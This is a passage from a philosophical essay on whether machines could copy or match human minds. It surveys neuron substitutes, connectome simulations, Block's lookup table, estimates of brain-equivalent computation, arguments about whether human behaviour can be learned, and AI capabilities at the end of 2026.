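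Simulating all the chemistry inside the chip might not be practical. Cao points out that simulating an interaction between two proteins for even a fraction of a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. A computation that is possible in principle can still be physically impossible in the time and space available to a neuron's replacement. She compares the problem to making a green brain. Being green or pinkish-grey has nothing to do with thinking, but perhaps no collection of materials would both look green and do everything else that a brain does.

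The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is also sceptical of silicon replacements. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), he argued that minds may depend on the way living things keep themselves going. Much of that activity happens among molecules that water constantly knocks about, and engineers don't usually build machines that work this way. He has also stressed the brain's large-scale electrical patterns, such as rhythms that spread across millions of cells. Chips could exchange the right messages without producing those patterns.

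There is evidence that electric fields affect neurons. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and colleagues applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage across the neurons' membranes by less than half a millivolt, but this was enough to influence when the neurons fired, especially when the fields varied slowly. A good replacement may therefore also have to produce an electric field and respond to one. That doesn't require a living cell, since any electrode can produce a field.

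In a related argument, Paul Thagard says that processing information takes energy, and that how a system gets and uses energy depends on its material. He concludes that we can't treat minds as independent of what they are made of, and uses this to question claims about artificial intelligence, the moral standing of robots and the transfer of minds into computers.

Thagard's argument shows that the material a thinking system is made of affects how much energy it needs. But machines can differ in how they are powered and still do the same things, as electric and petrol cars do. Energy would limit which capacities a machine could have only if the machine couldn't get enough of it, or couldn't get rid of the heat, while working at the required speed. In a passage that Poczobut quotes in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, Thagard says that some future simulations might be conscious,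 but that it is equally plausible that they won't be.

### What a substitute can leave out

Functionalists answer Cao by asking which of these differences affect the capacity in question. A dialysis machine, for example, does one of a kidney's jobs without another. It filters the blood, but unlike a kidney it doesn't produce erythropoietin, a hormone that causes the body to make red blood cells, so many patients become anaemic and need injections of a similar hormone. The machine keeps people alive even though it is much larger than a kidney and filters less well.

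An artificial neuron might similarly separate jobs that a living one combines. Engineers might not need adenosine to make a brain sleepy after a long day. They could instead record how long each chip had been active and gradually make all the chips less responsive, which would have the same effect. If the whole brain were artificial, it would have no living cells that needed adenosine itself.

Cao can reply that the brain's functions may be harder to separate than the kidney's. For instance, adenosine affects blood vessels as well as neurons, and changes in blood flow may also affect neurons. If each effect depends on many others, leaving one out could change the rest. This is a reason to test substitutes rather than assume that they will work or fail. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties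 matter there. She mainly doubts that we can copy everything a mind does in ordinary life.

The two sides also start from different places. One starts with a whole living brain and finds more and more that a replacement must match, while the other starts with a capacity and can ignore whatever doesn't affect it. Pelczar takes the second approach far enough to be willing to credit an enormous lookup table with a mind. Nothing in the table corresponds to any neuron, so a person can accept replacing neurons one by one with matching chips and still deny that the table thinks.

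### Attempts to build a neuron

Researchers have tried a small version of the replacement operation. Lobsters have a circuit of about fourteen neurons that produces a regular rhythm in part of the stomach. In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues reported that they had built an electronic neuron that fired in similar bursts and connected it to living cells from this circuit, so that each influenced the other. When the living network had lost its normal rhythm, the electronic neuron restored it.

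This is direct evidence for the third premise, because the living cells worked with an electronic neuron that contained none of a real neuron's chemistry. But the electronic neuron had a simple job, the experimenters adjusted the strength of the connection, and the rhythm didn't depend on the electronic neuron learning anything.

In 2019 Kamal Abu-Hassan, Alain Nogaret and colleagues described silicon chips that imitated two kinds of rat neuron, one from a memory area and the other from the network that controls breathing. They adjusted the chips' artificial ion channels until the chips' voltages closely followed those of the living cells under many different electric currents. Matching a cell's response to a current is much simpler than matching its response to thousands of separate synapses.

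In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate how a neuron responds to input from its synapses. They sent random spikes through more than a thousand synapses into a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the rat's cortex, and trained the networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the model neuron would fire. The networks needed about five to eight layers to do this well, and a good one had seven layers of 128 units. So a single neuron is far more complicated than the threshold device of McCulloch and Pitts.

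Most of the complexity came from the NMDA receptors at some synapses. These receptors let current through only if the chemical signal has arrived and the voltage there is already raised. Inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can therefore strengthen one another, and each branch behaves a little like a separate unit. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with only one hidden layer was enough.

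This result supports Cao's claim that molecular details matter to what a neuron does, but it also supports her opponents. The artificial network has no receptors, yet it reproduces their effect on the spikes by multiplying and adding numbers, as a functionalist would expect of a good substitute.

The network's accuracy is easy to overestimate. It scored about 0.99 out of a perfect 1 on a measure of how well it ranked the milliseconds with spikes above those without. But a neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. If a network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the silent ones, it would produce about two false spikes for every real one. Whether that would matter depends on the surrounding circuit. The network was also trained to match a model neuron with fixed synapses, so the study doesn't establish how many layers it would take to match a living neuron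 that learns.

Living substitutes have done more. In 2022 Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues reported growing clusters of human brain cells in a laboratory and transplanting them into newborn rats. The human neurons matured and connected with the rats' own, and some responded when the experimenters moved the rats' whiskers. Once the rats had been trained, the experimenters could make them seek a reward by activating the human cells with light. These results are good evidence for the third premise if a laboratory-grown cell counts as another mechanism, but Cao would expect them, because the substitutes are neurons.

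### Wiring diagrams of flies and worms

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Philip Shiu and colleagues, 2024) uses one to simulate the brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection depends only on its number of synapses, and whether a neuron excites or inhibits others depends on the chemical it probably releases.

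The researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar and observed which others fired. They found a path to a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They then checked the model's predictions against living flies, partly by using light to switch particular neurons on or off. Of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% agreed with the experiments, even though the model treats all neurons as nearly identical and adjusts only one number to fit the data.

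The model omits direct electrical connections between neurons, differences in the neurons' shapes, and the slower chemical signals that spread beyond synapses. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. It doesn't learn, and hunger doesn't change its response to sugar as it would in a real fly. Most of the predictions concerned short chains of events, such as a taste leading to a movement, where these omissions might matter least.

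A second fly model shows how to fill some of the gaps. Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues (2024) simulated 64 types of neuron that process what the fly sees. The connectome provided the wiring but not the properties of the cells, so the researchers estimated those properties by training the model to detect movement in videos. The simulated neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. For detecting movement, the wiring and the task together were enough to predict much of what individual cells do.

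In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and presented it as a whole-brain emulation with a body. Its brain was essentially Shiu and colleagues' model, attached to a simulated body developed by other researchers. Signals from a small number of the brain's output neurons steered ready-made controllers, which computed the leg movements. The demonstration isn't evidence that the model includes everything in a fly's brain or that the connectome alone can make a fly walk.

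The roundworm *C. elegans* seems an easier case, as it has only 302 neurons and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, simulations reproduce only some of its behaviour. A 2024 model by Mengdi Zhao and colleagues combined 136 simulated neurons with a simulated body, and the simulated worm moved towards food in a zigzag like a real one. But the researchers had to train the strengths of the connections, because the wiring diagram doesn't give them.

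This is difficult partly because some signals travel outside the wiring between neurons. Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in living worms one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from the predictions of a model based on the connectome. Some neurons influenced others through chemicals released outside the synapses. A faithful simulation of a worm therefore has to include at least the effects of those chemicals, as Cao's argument would suggest.

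*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, divides emulation into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building models that combine the two. The fly and worm results show that a map of the connections isn't enough, because two brains with the same wiring can behave differently if their synapses differ in strength. Researchers can't yet read most of those strengths from a map.

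### Devices in human brains

More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which replace a step in hearing. Normally, about 3,500 inner hair cells in each ear turn vibrations into signals for the auditory nerve. When these cells no longer work, an implant can divide the sound from a microphone into frequency bands and stimulate the nerve with up to 22 electrodes. Many users can understand speech in a quiet room, including over the telephone, but they have much more trouble with music and noisy restaurants.

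These devices also provide evidence about how much detail a replacement must preserve. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues replaced the fine detail of recorded speech with a few bands of noise that rose and fell in loudness as the original did. Listeners with normal hearing could recognise most of the speech with three or four bands. A substitute for the hair cells can therefore discard most of the detail they transmit and still support conversation, though not the enjoyment of music such as opera. However, the rest of the auditory system is still alive, and it adapts over months to the unfamiliar signals it receives.

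Devices for the hippocampus, an area that helps form memories, come closer to replacing neurons inside the brain. In 2011 Theodore Berger and colleagues recorded spikes in two connected parts of the rat hippocampus while the animals remembered which lever they had pressed. The researchers fitted a mathematical model that predicted activity in the second part from activity in the first. When they disrupted signals in the hippocampus with a drug, the rats' memory got worse. When electrodes delivered the pattern the model predicted, the rats' performance recovered.

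Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) tried a similar method in eight people who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. The participants saw a picture and later had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation based on each person's successful memories improved their short-term performance by about 37% and their memory after a longer delay by about 35%.

The rat experiment is better evidence for replacement, because the model made up for a connection that had stopped working. The human experiment shows that an artificial pattern of spikes can help a living hippocampus, but not that a device can replace one. In both experiments, the device passed on a pattern that the surrounding tissue could use, but it did not store the memory itself. The neurons still did the part of the job that involves lasting chemical change.

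### Which grain for which capacity

| Capacity | Grain that has worked so far | What nobody has replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a simple rhythm | The firing pattern of one cell, with adjustable connections | The other cells in the circuit |
| Understanding speech in quiet | The loudness of a few bands of frequency | The auditory nerve and everything beyond it |
| Short responses to taste or touch in a fly | Wiring and simple threshold neurons | The effects of hunger, mood and learning |
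| Detecting movement in a fly | Wiring, with cell properties found by training | Slow chemical signals |
| Remembering a recent item | Patterns of spikes between groups of cells | The living tissue that keeps the memory |

These results favour comparing brains and machines at a coarse grain when a capacity depends on passing signals quickly. The substitutes left out almost all of the neuron's chemistry and still worked, or at least predicted what the living cells would do. Matching the wiring and spikes may be nearly enough for perceiving speech or reacting to sugar.

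To support learning over days, alertness or changes in behaviour caused by hunger, a substitute would also have to match the effects of slower chemical signals. The worm recordings are the best evidence here that wiring alone isn't enough, but they don't show that a substitute needs the same molecules. A simulated chemical that spreads at the right speed and changes the right neurons might be enough, just as the artificial network didn't need NMDA receptors. Testing this would require a device that learned or changed its state as a neuron does, over weeks and in contact with living cells.

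No experiment has yet shown how detailed a copy of a brain would have to be to speak a language or plan a holiday. Those capacities use perception, memory and learning together, so the copy might need as much detail as the most demanding of the three requires.

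## Whether what is possible in principle could be built

A copy of a brain in that much detail might be possible in principle and still be far beyond anything people could make. Many things are possible in principle if we ignore the resources needed to build them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme example, an imaginary machine that can hold any conversation just by looking up its replies.

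### A table of every conversation

Block's machine takes Turing's test by typing to a judge for a fixed time, such as an hour. It has a list of every conversation of that length in which its own side sounds like a sensible person. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

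Suppose that the vocabulary is 10,000 words and that a conversation is 100 words long, which is less than a minute of speech. There are then 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible sequences of words. Most are gibberish, but the table has to cover gibberish because the judge is free to type it. The machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type, so if half of the words are the judge's, the table has to cover about 10²⁰⁰ cases. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing one case on each atom would take 10¹²⁰ universes.

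The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates the size of the table needed for an hour-long test. He limits the judge to messages of 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and still counts about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages, so even the replies to the judge's opening message wouldn't fit into the universe. For fifty exchanges he gives a total of about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, although his figures multiply out to more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

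Programmers could shorten the table with a few tricks. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep", the machine could store the name in one place instead of having separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio. McDermott doesn't allow this, because the program is supposed to be trivial. Storing a few names would hardly shorten the table, and anyone who found enough tricks to fit the program into a real computer would have solved most of the problems of artificial intelligence.

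Block suggested that the table might fit into a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible. If no such part exists, the table is possible only in the sense that its description contains no contradiction.

### What the table proves

Block said that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that sensible conversation isn't enough for intelligence, and that it also matters how a machine produces its replies. Pelczar is willing to credit such a table with a mind. McDermott argues that the example doesn't settle the question, because it depends on where the replies came from.

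It is obviously cheating if an actor secretly answers the judge's messages. Now suppose a vast team of actors records a reply to every possible next message, and the machine plays back the right one. The judge is still talking to the actors, only with a delay, whether they work two messages ahead or fifty. A table that actors wrote would therefore just pass on their intelligence, and McDermott excludes it from the test.

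McDermott suggests another way to get the table. Suppose a program models a person's mind well enough to hold a conversation. In an hour it can go through only a finite number of states, so automatic rules could rewrite it as a tree with a branch for every message the judge might send, just as a program that adds two one-digit numbers could become a table of 100 sums. He thinks the giant table would be an optimised version of the original program, with the same intelligence and a lifespan of one hour.

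This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the machine must be stupid because looking things up is easy, since the intelligence might belong to the table as a whole. It is less clear that the machine is intelligent while the judge is using it. Somebody has to add to fill in the 100 sums, but not to read one off. If the rewriting rules have to work out every reply in advance, the table may be a recording of the program's thinking, just as the other table was a recording of the actors' thinking.

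McDermott also points out that one possible lookup table would contain the answer to every mathematical question short enough to type, and that another would produce symphonies in the style of Mozart. We can be sure that such tables are possible without knowing the contents of a single useful entry. Similarly, a proof only that some machine could have human capacities may give an engineer no idea how to build one.

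### What a builder needs

To open a safe, a thief must be able to turn the dial and must have either the combination or enough time to try them all. Trying all million six-digit combinations at five seconds each would take about two months. Trying every forty-digit combination would take far too long, so the thief would have to know the right one.

Similarly, somebody who wants to build a mind needs enough hardware, and must either know what to build or find it by search or training. Block's table meets none of these requirements, since there is no room for it, nobody knows what to write in it, and nobody could find the right entries by trial and error.

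A mind doesn't need hardware on that scale, since the brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. Cognitive scientists generally assume that any account of a human capacity must be consistent with such limits. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018) calls this assumption the tractable cognition thesis. People could not think by a process that needed more particles than the universe contains. So a shortage of hardware can't rule out every machine with our capacities, though it could rule out a particular kind.

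### How much computing would match a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimated the computing power a digital computer would need. He measured it in floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. He compared four methods of making the estimate.

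One method is to estimate how many operations a computer would need to simulate the brain's signalling. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. So between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. If the computer needs between 1 and 100 operations per spike, it has to perform between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.

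Another method scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1997 that a computer could do the work of the retina with about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which suggests about 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does.

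Carlsmith also looked for an upper limit based on energy. According to a principle of the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one binary digit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With 20 watts, a brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ digits a second. It probably erases far fewer, since cells use far more energy than this minimum. His last method compared how fast brains and computers can move information between their parts, but it didn't give a firm figure.

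Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at less than 10%. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second.

| Operations needed per second | H100 chips | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | One hundredth of a chip | 7 watts |
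| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 700 megawatts |

If the lowest figure is right, the chip already uses less energy than a brain for the same work. If the highest is right, the brain is 35 million times as efficient as the chip, and matching one person would take the output of a large power station. Even that is physically possible, and the largest AI companies can now afford a million chips.

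Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. They also cover only arithmetic, but a computer needs memory too. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 trillion bytes, and an H100 holds 80 billion. A simulation could therefore need 1,250 chips to hold its data, even if one chip could do its arithmetic.

The answer also depends on how much detail the machine must copy. The artificial network that imitated a single rat neuron needs about ten million operations to predict one millisecond of activity, so 86 billion such networks would need about 10²¹ operations a second. A substitute for a neuron that needs less computation may exist, but nobody has shown that it would be good enough. Simulating every molecule would take far more computation than anything in the table. A shortage of computing power is therefore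 an objection only to digital computers that copy the brain in very fine detail.

### Learning to behave like a person

If the hardware is sufficient but nobody knows how to write the program, the obvious alternative is to train one on examples of what people do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that this can't work in practice. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, and that a machine with our capacities is therefore possible in principle, but they claim to prove that finding such a machine by learning is intractable.

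A method is tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, which a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2*ⁿ* steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She is looking for a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

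Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* binary digits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the ones that people might show in that situation. A program that guessed at random would be right with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|, which is 25% if four out of sixteen behaviours are human-like. The program has to beat this by some margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵏ for some fixed *k*. If the margin is 1/*n*² and *n* is 100, a score of 25.01% is enough. Her method doesn't always have to succeed, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

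The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody gives you examples that each pair a string of *n* binary digits with a single digit, and promises that either some short, fast program always predicts the single digit correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as thousands of scheduling and routing problems for which nobody has found a fast method that always works. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

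Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. You could run it several times on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best one clearly beat a coin toss, you would know that the short, fast program existed. If none did, you could be nearly certain that no such program existed. So a fast method for her problem would also be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her problem has none either.

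They infer that any system people build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call current systems decoys. They extend this to individual capacities such as language and reasoning, because these also have to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece, because making the pieces and putting them together in a reasonable time would itself be a tractable way to make the whole.

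### What the proof assumes about people

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof switches from one kind of example to another. Dr Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but those in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns that no person has ever shown. Her method might be excellent at learning from human behaviour and useless on these other patterns, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

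Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and nearly all our sentences follow some grammar. By contrast, a cryptographic function is designed to scramble its input so that nobody can learn from examples how the output depends on it. The proof shows that no method can learn every pattern, including scrambled ones, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

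Guerzhoy shows what is wrong with the proof by applying it to another task. The mathematics doesn't describe people, so we could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and prove that no computer can learn to label them, although computers learned to do this years ago. The proof would even apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones.

Part of the explanation is that real learning methods have inductive biases, meaning they find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet checked every part of a picture for the same small features, which suits photographs because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. A method with the right bias for human behaviour might succeed where a general one would fail. Children seem to have such a bias, since they learn to talk within a few years from the people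 around them.

Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by pointing out that people can carry out any computation with pencil and paper, and that some of their behaviour is therefore as hard to learn as a scrambled code. If the examples include what people write down along the way, the task may become much easier to learn. If they leave it out, the machine fails only because somebody has hidden the relevant information. Nobody could learn to predict a message encoded with a secret key either, but this doesn't make human conversation unlearnable.

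I find no gap in this reply, which defeats the proof but not the conclusion.

Guerzhoy himself says he hasn't proved that learning from human behaviour is tractable. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim of intractability in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and still describe AI systems as decoys.

The low standard in the theorem also makes it easier to challenge. Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than chance, and a random string of letters is almost never a sensible answer to a question. Any program that usually answers in relevant English is far above that level. Van Rooij and colleagues say that such programs look human only in undemanding tests, but their theorem doesn't require a program to pass a demanding one. A better defence is that the theorem is about how the resources needed grow as situations become more complicated, so success in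 simple situations doesn't contradict it.

Even if the proof were sound, it would count only against building a machine by working backwards from examples of human behaviour. Somebody who copied a brain's structure would have information that Dr Ingenia doesn't.

### Whether the brain is too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith, an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, make a broader case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which first came out in 2022. It goes roughly like this:

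1. A computer with general intelligence would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system, or do something equivalent.
2. To do that, it would have to run an adequate mathematical model.
3. The brain and nervous system are a complex system, and nobody can model such systems well enough.
4. So no computer will have general intelligence.

They call a system complex, rather than just complicated, if it constantly takes in energy, has no clear boundary with its surroundings, and develops new kinds of parts and new ways for them to interact. Data from its past may therefore be a poor guide to its future. Conversation is an example, since people invent words, change the subject and react to things that have never happened before. By contrast, astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system has a few large bodies, one dominant force and laws that stay the same.

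Landgrebe and Smith make the same objection to machine learning. A trained network is also a mathematical model, and it fits the examples it has already seen. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, they say that language models only calculate the most likely sequence of symbols and understand neither the questions nor their own answers.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility, not a logical one, and only for the mathematics we have now. The first point is of little help to an engineer, who wants to know what is practical. The second is more useful, because mathematicians may develop better methods. Rapaport also argues that a perfect model may be unnecessary. A machine needs to do what a brain does, and it could do that without predicting everything that happens in a brain.

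As we saw with the brain's noise, a simulation only has to follow a course that a brain could well have taken. Computers can already do this for the weather, where they simulate a plausible summer rather than the actual one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that meteorologists know the equations for air and water, which don't change, whereas nobody has such equations for a mind. That is true, but it is a reason to think the job is hard, not impossible. People also have only past experience to learn from, and they cope with new situations partly by continuing to learn, which a machine could also do.

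If Landgrebe and Smith are right, their argument rules out every digital computer, however people program or train it, but not every machine. The human neurons in rats' brains developed and made connections without anybody having a mathematical model of them. Engineers might similarly grow an intelligent system that they couldn't model.

### Evolution as a search

Chalmers's argument from evolution is the best reason to think that somebody could find such a system without understanding it. But we would see that evolution had produced intelligence here however unlikely that was. If intelligent life appears on only one in a trillion of the planets where life begins, everyone who wonders about it still lives on one of those planets. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that animals outside our own line of descent are better evidence, because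 we would be here whether or not those animals had become clever. Octopuses and crows both solve problems, and their last common ancestors with us were much simpler. This suggests that evolution can produce some kinds of intelligence fairly easily, but no other living species has anything like human language.

The search was also enormous. Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* (2014) that simulating all the nervous systems in a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. At the low end of that range, the simulation would take a million H100 chips about ten billion years. Engineers could probably use far less computation, because natural selection also acted on traits such as disease resistance and the ability to find mates, and each generation took time to grow up, but nobody knows whether they could reduce it enough.

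Evolution also wasn't aiming at any particular result. We chose human capacities as the target after evolution had produced them, so its success is weak evidence that a second search would produce them too. That search might instead produce something equally clever that didn't reason or use language as we do. This would matter more to somebody who wants a machine to plan as humans do than to somebody who only wants one that can plan.

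The result of the search, the human genome, is surprisingly short. It has about three billion letters, each of which takes two binary digits to record, so it fits into less than a gigabyte. But the genome is not a complete recipe for a brain, so its small size doesn't mean that knowing what to build would be easy. Only a living cell can carry out the recipe, and the brain it produces then needs years among other people before it can hold a conversation.

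## What existing AI systems show

Large language models also learn from people, but not as children do. Developers train an artificial network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, then train it further by rewarding answers that human raters approve or that pass automatic checks. The finished network runs on digital hardware, usually inside a harness, a program that gives it tasks, lets it use tools and records what it has done.

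If a system like this succeeds at a task, it shows that this kind of machine can have the capacity as the test measured it, but a failure shows only that this network failed with this training and harness.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how little a failure can prove. It is a set of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI system scored about half of one percent when the games came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 62.7%, so the low scores in March did not show that such machines can't learn unfamiliar games.

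### The record at the end of 2026

The strongest results are in mathematics. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI paid for the original problems and has had access to many of them, so a high score could in principle be partly due to familiarity with them.

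In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He says Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The check doesn't establish that the statement proved is really the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to confirm that. Mowshowitz's post is only a commentator's summary, and he doesn't explain how much of the work was Alpöge's. If the claim holds up, it is very strong evidence that this kind of machine can do original mathematics, at least with a mathematician's help, because the model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found.

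The figure usually quoted for programming and AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks and then estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) traces the rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

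Models do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the standard there is agreement with human judges, the scores can't distinguish different judgment from worse judgment. But the test designs were probably bad, since no researcher wanted to use them.

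OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports uneven results in real work. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Models also differ in their strengths. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* finds that Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering, so one language model's failure isn't good evidence even about other language models.

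Controlling a body is harder still. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, programs controlled a simulated two-armed robot through fifty household tasks. The winner scored about 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The organisers had supplied 10,000 demonstrations in which people steered the same robot, so the robot's body wasn't the obstacle. This result is a year old, and newer systems may do much better.

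Language models also don't learn from experience as people do, because their connection strengths stay the same in ordinary use. A model can save a telephone number in a file and look it up the next day, as a person could with a notebook, but using the number every day doesn't make the model more likely to know it without the file. This limit comes from how people use the models at present and may not be permanent, since developers can retrain the network.

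### Fair comparisons

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that people comparing machines with humans often forget the difference between competence, the psychologists' term for a capacity, and performance. A machine might fail a test because it lacks the capacity, or because something about the test prevents it from using the capacity.

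One of his examples is about pictures designed to fool image-recognition networks. Most people see only meaningless patterns, but a network confidently labels one picture a starfish and another a penguin. This difference may not mean that the network sees differently from us, because people can describe a pattern in any words they like, while the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, with no option for "just a pattern". Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone restricted people in a similar way. They showed them the same pictures with two labels, the network's and a random one, and asked which label a machine had chosen. People picked the right one about three quarters of the time.

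So part of the difference between people and the network came from the question people were asked. But the experiment doesn't show that people and the network see in the same way, because the people knew they were guessing which label a machine would give, while the network labeled the image a starfish with high confidence.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for one cause of unfair comparisons, which is judging other minds by an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. He first applied it to research on animals, and later to neural networks. For example, critics complain that a network needs thousands of pictures to learn what a dog is, while a child needs to see only one or two dogs. Buckner replies that a child sees each dog from many angles, and that the brain may replay the experience afterwards. If a child's eyes settle on a new point three times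 a second, ten minutes with a dog provides 1,800 views.

That reply works well for vision but less well for language. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of ten. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 100,000 times as many words. Replaying conversations in memory is unlikely to make up that difference, so the model probably learns language less efficiently than a child, though it may still know the language by the end of training.

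Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two further mistakes in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). The first is to overlook demands a test makes that are unrelated to the ability being tested. A model asked whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is grammatical may answer wrongly, even though it nearly always writes "are" in such sentences. People can also speak correctly for years without being able to answer questions about grammar.

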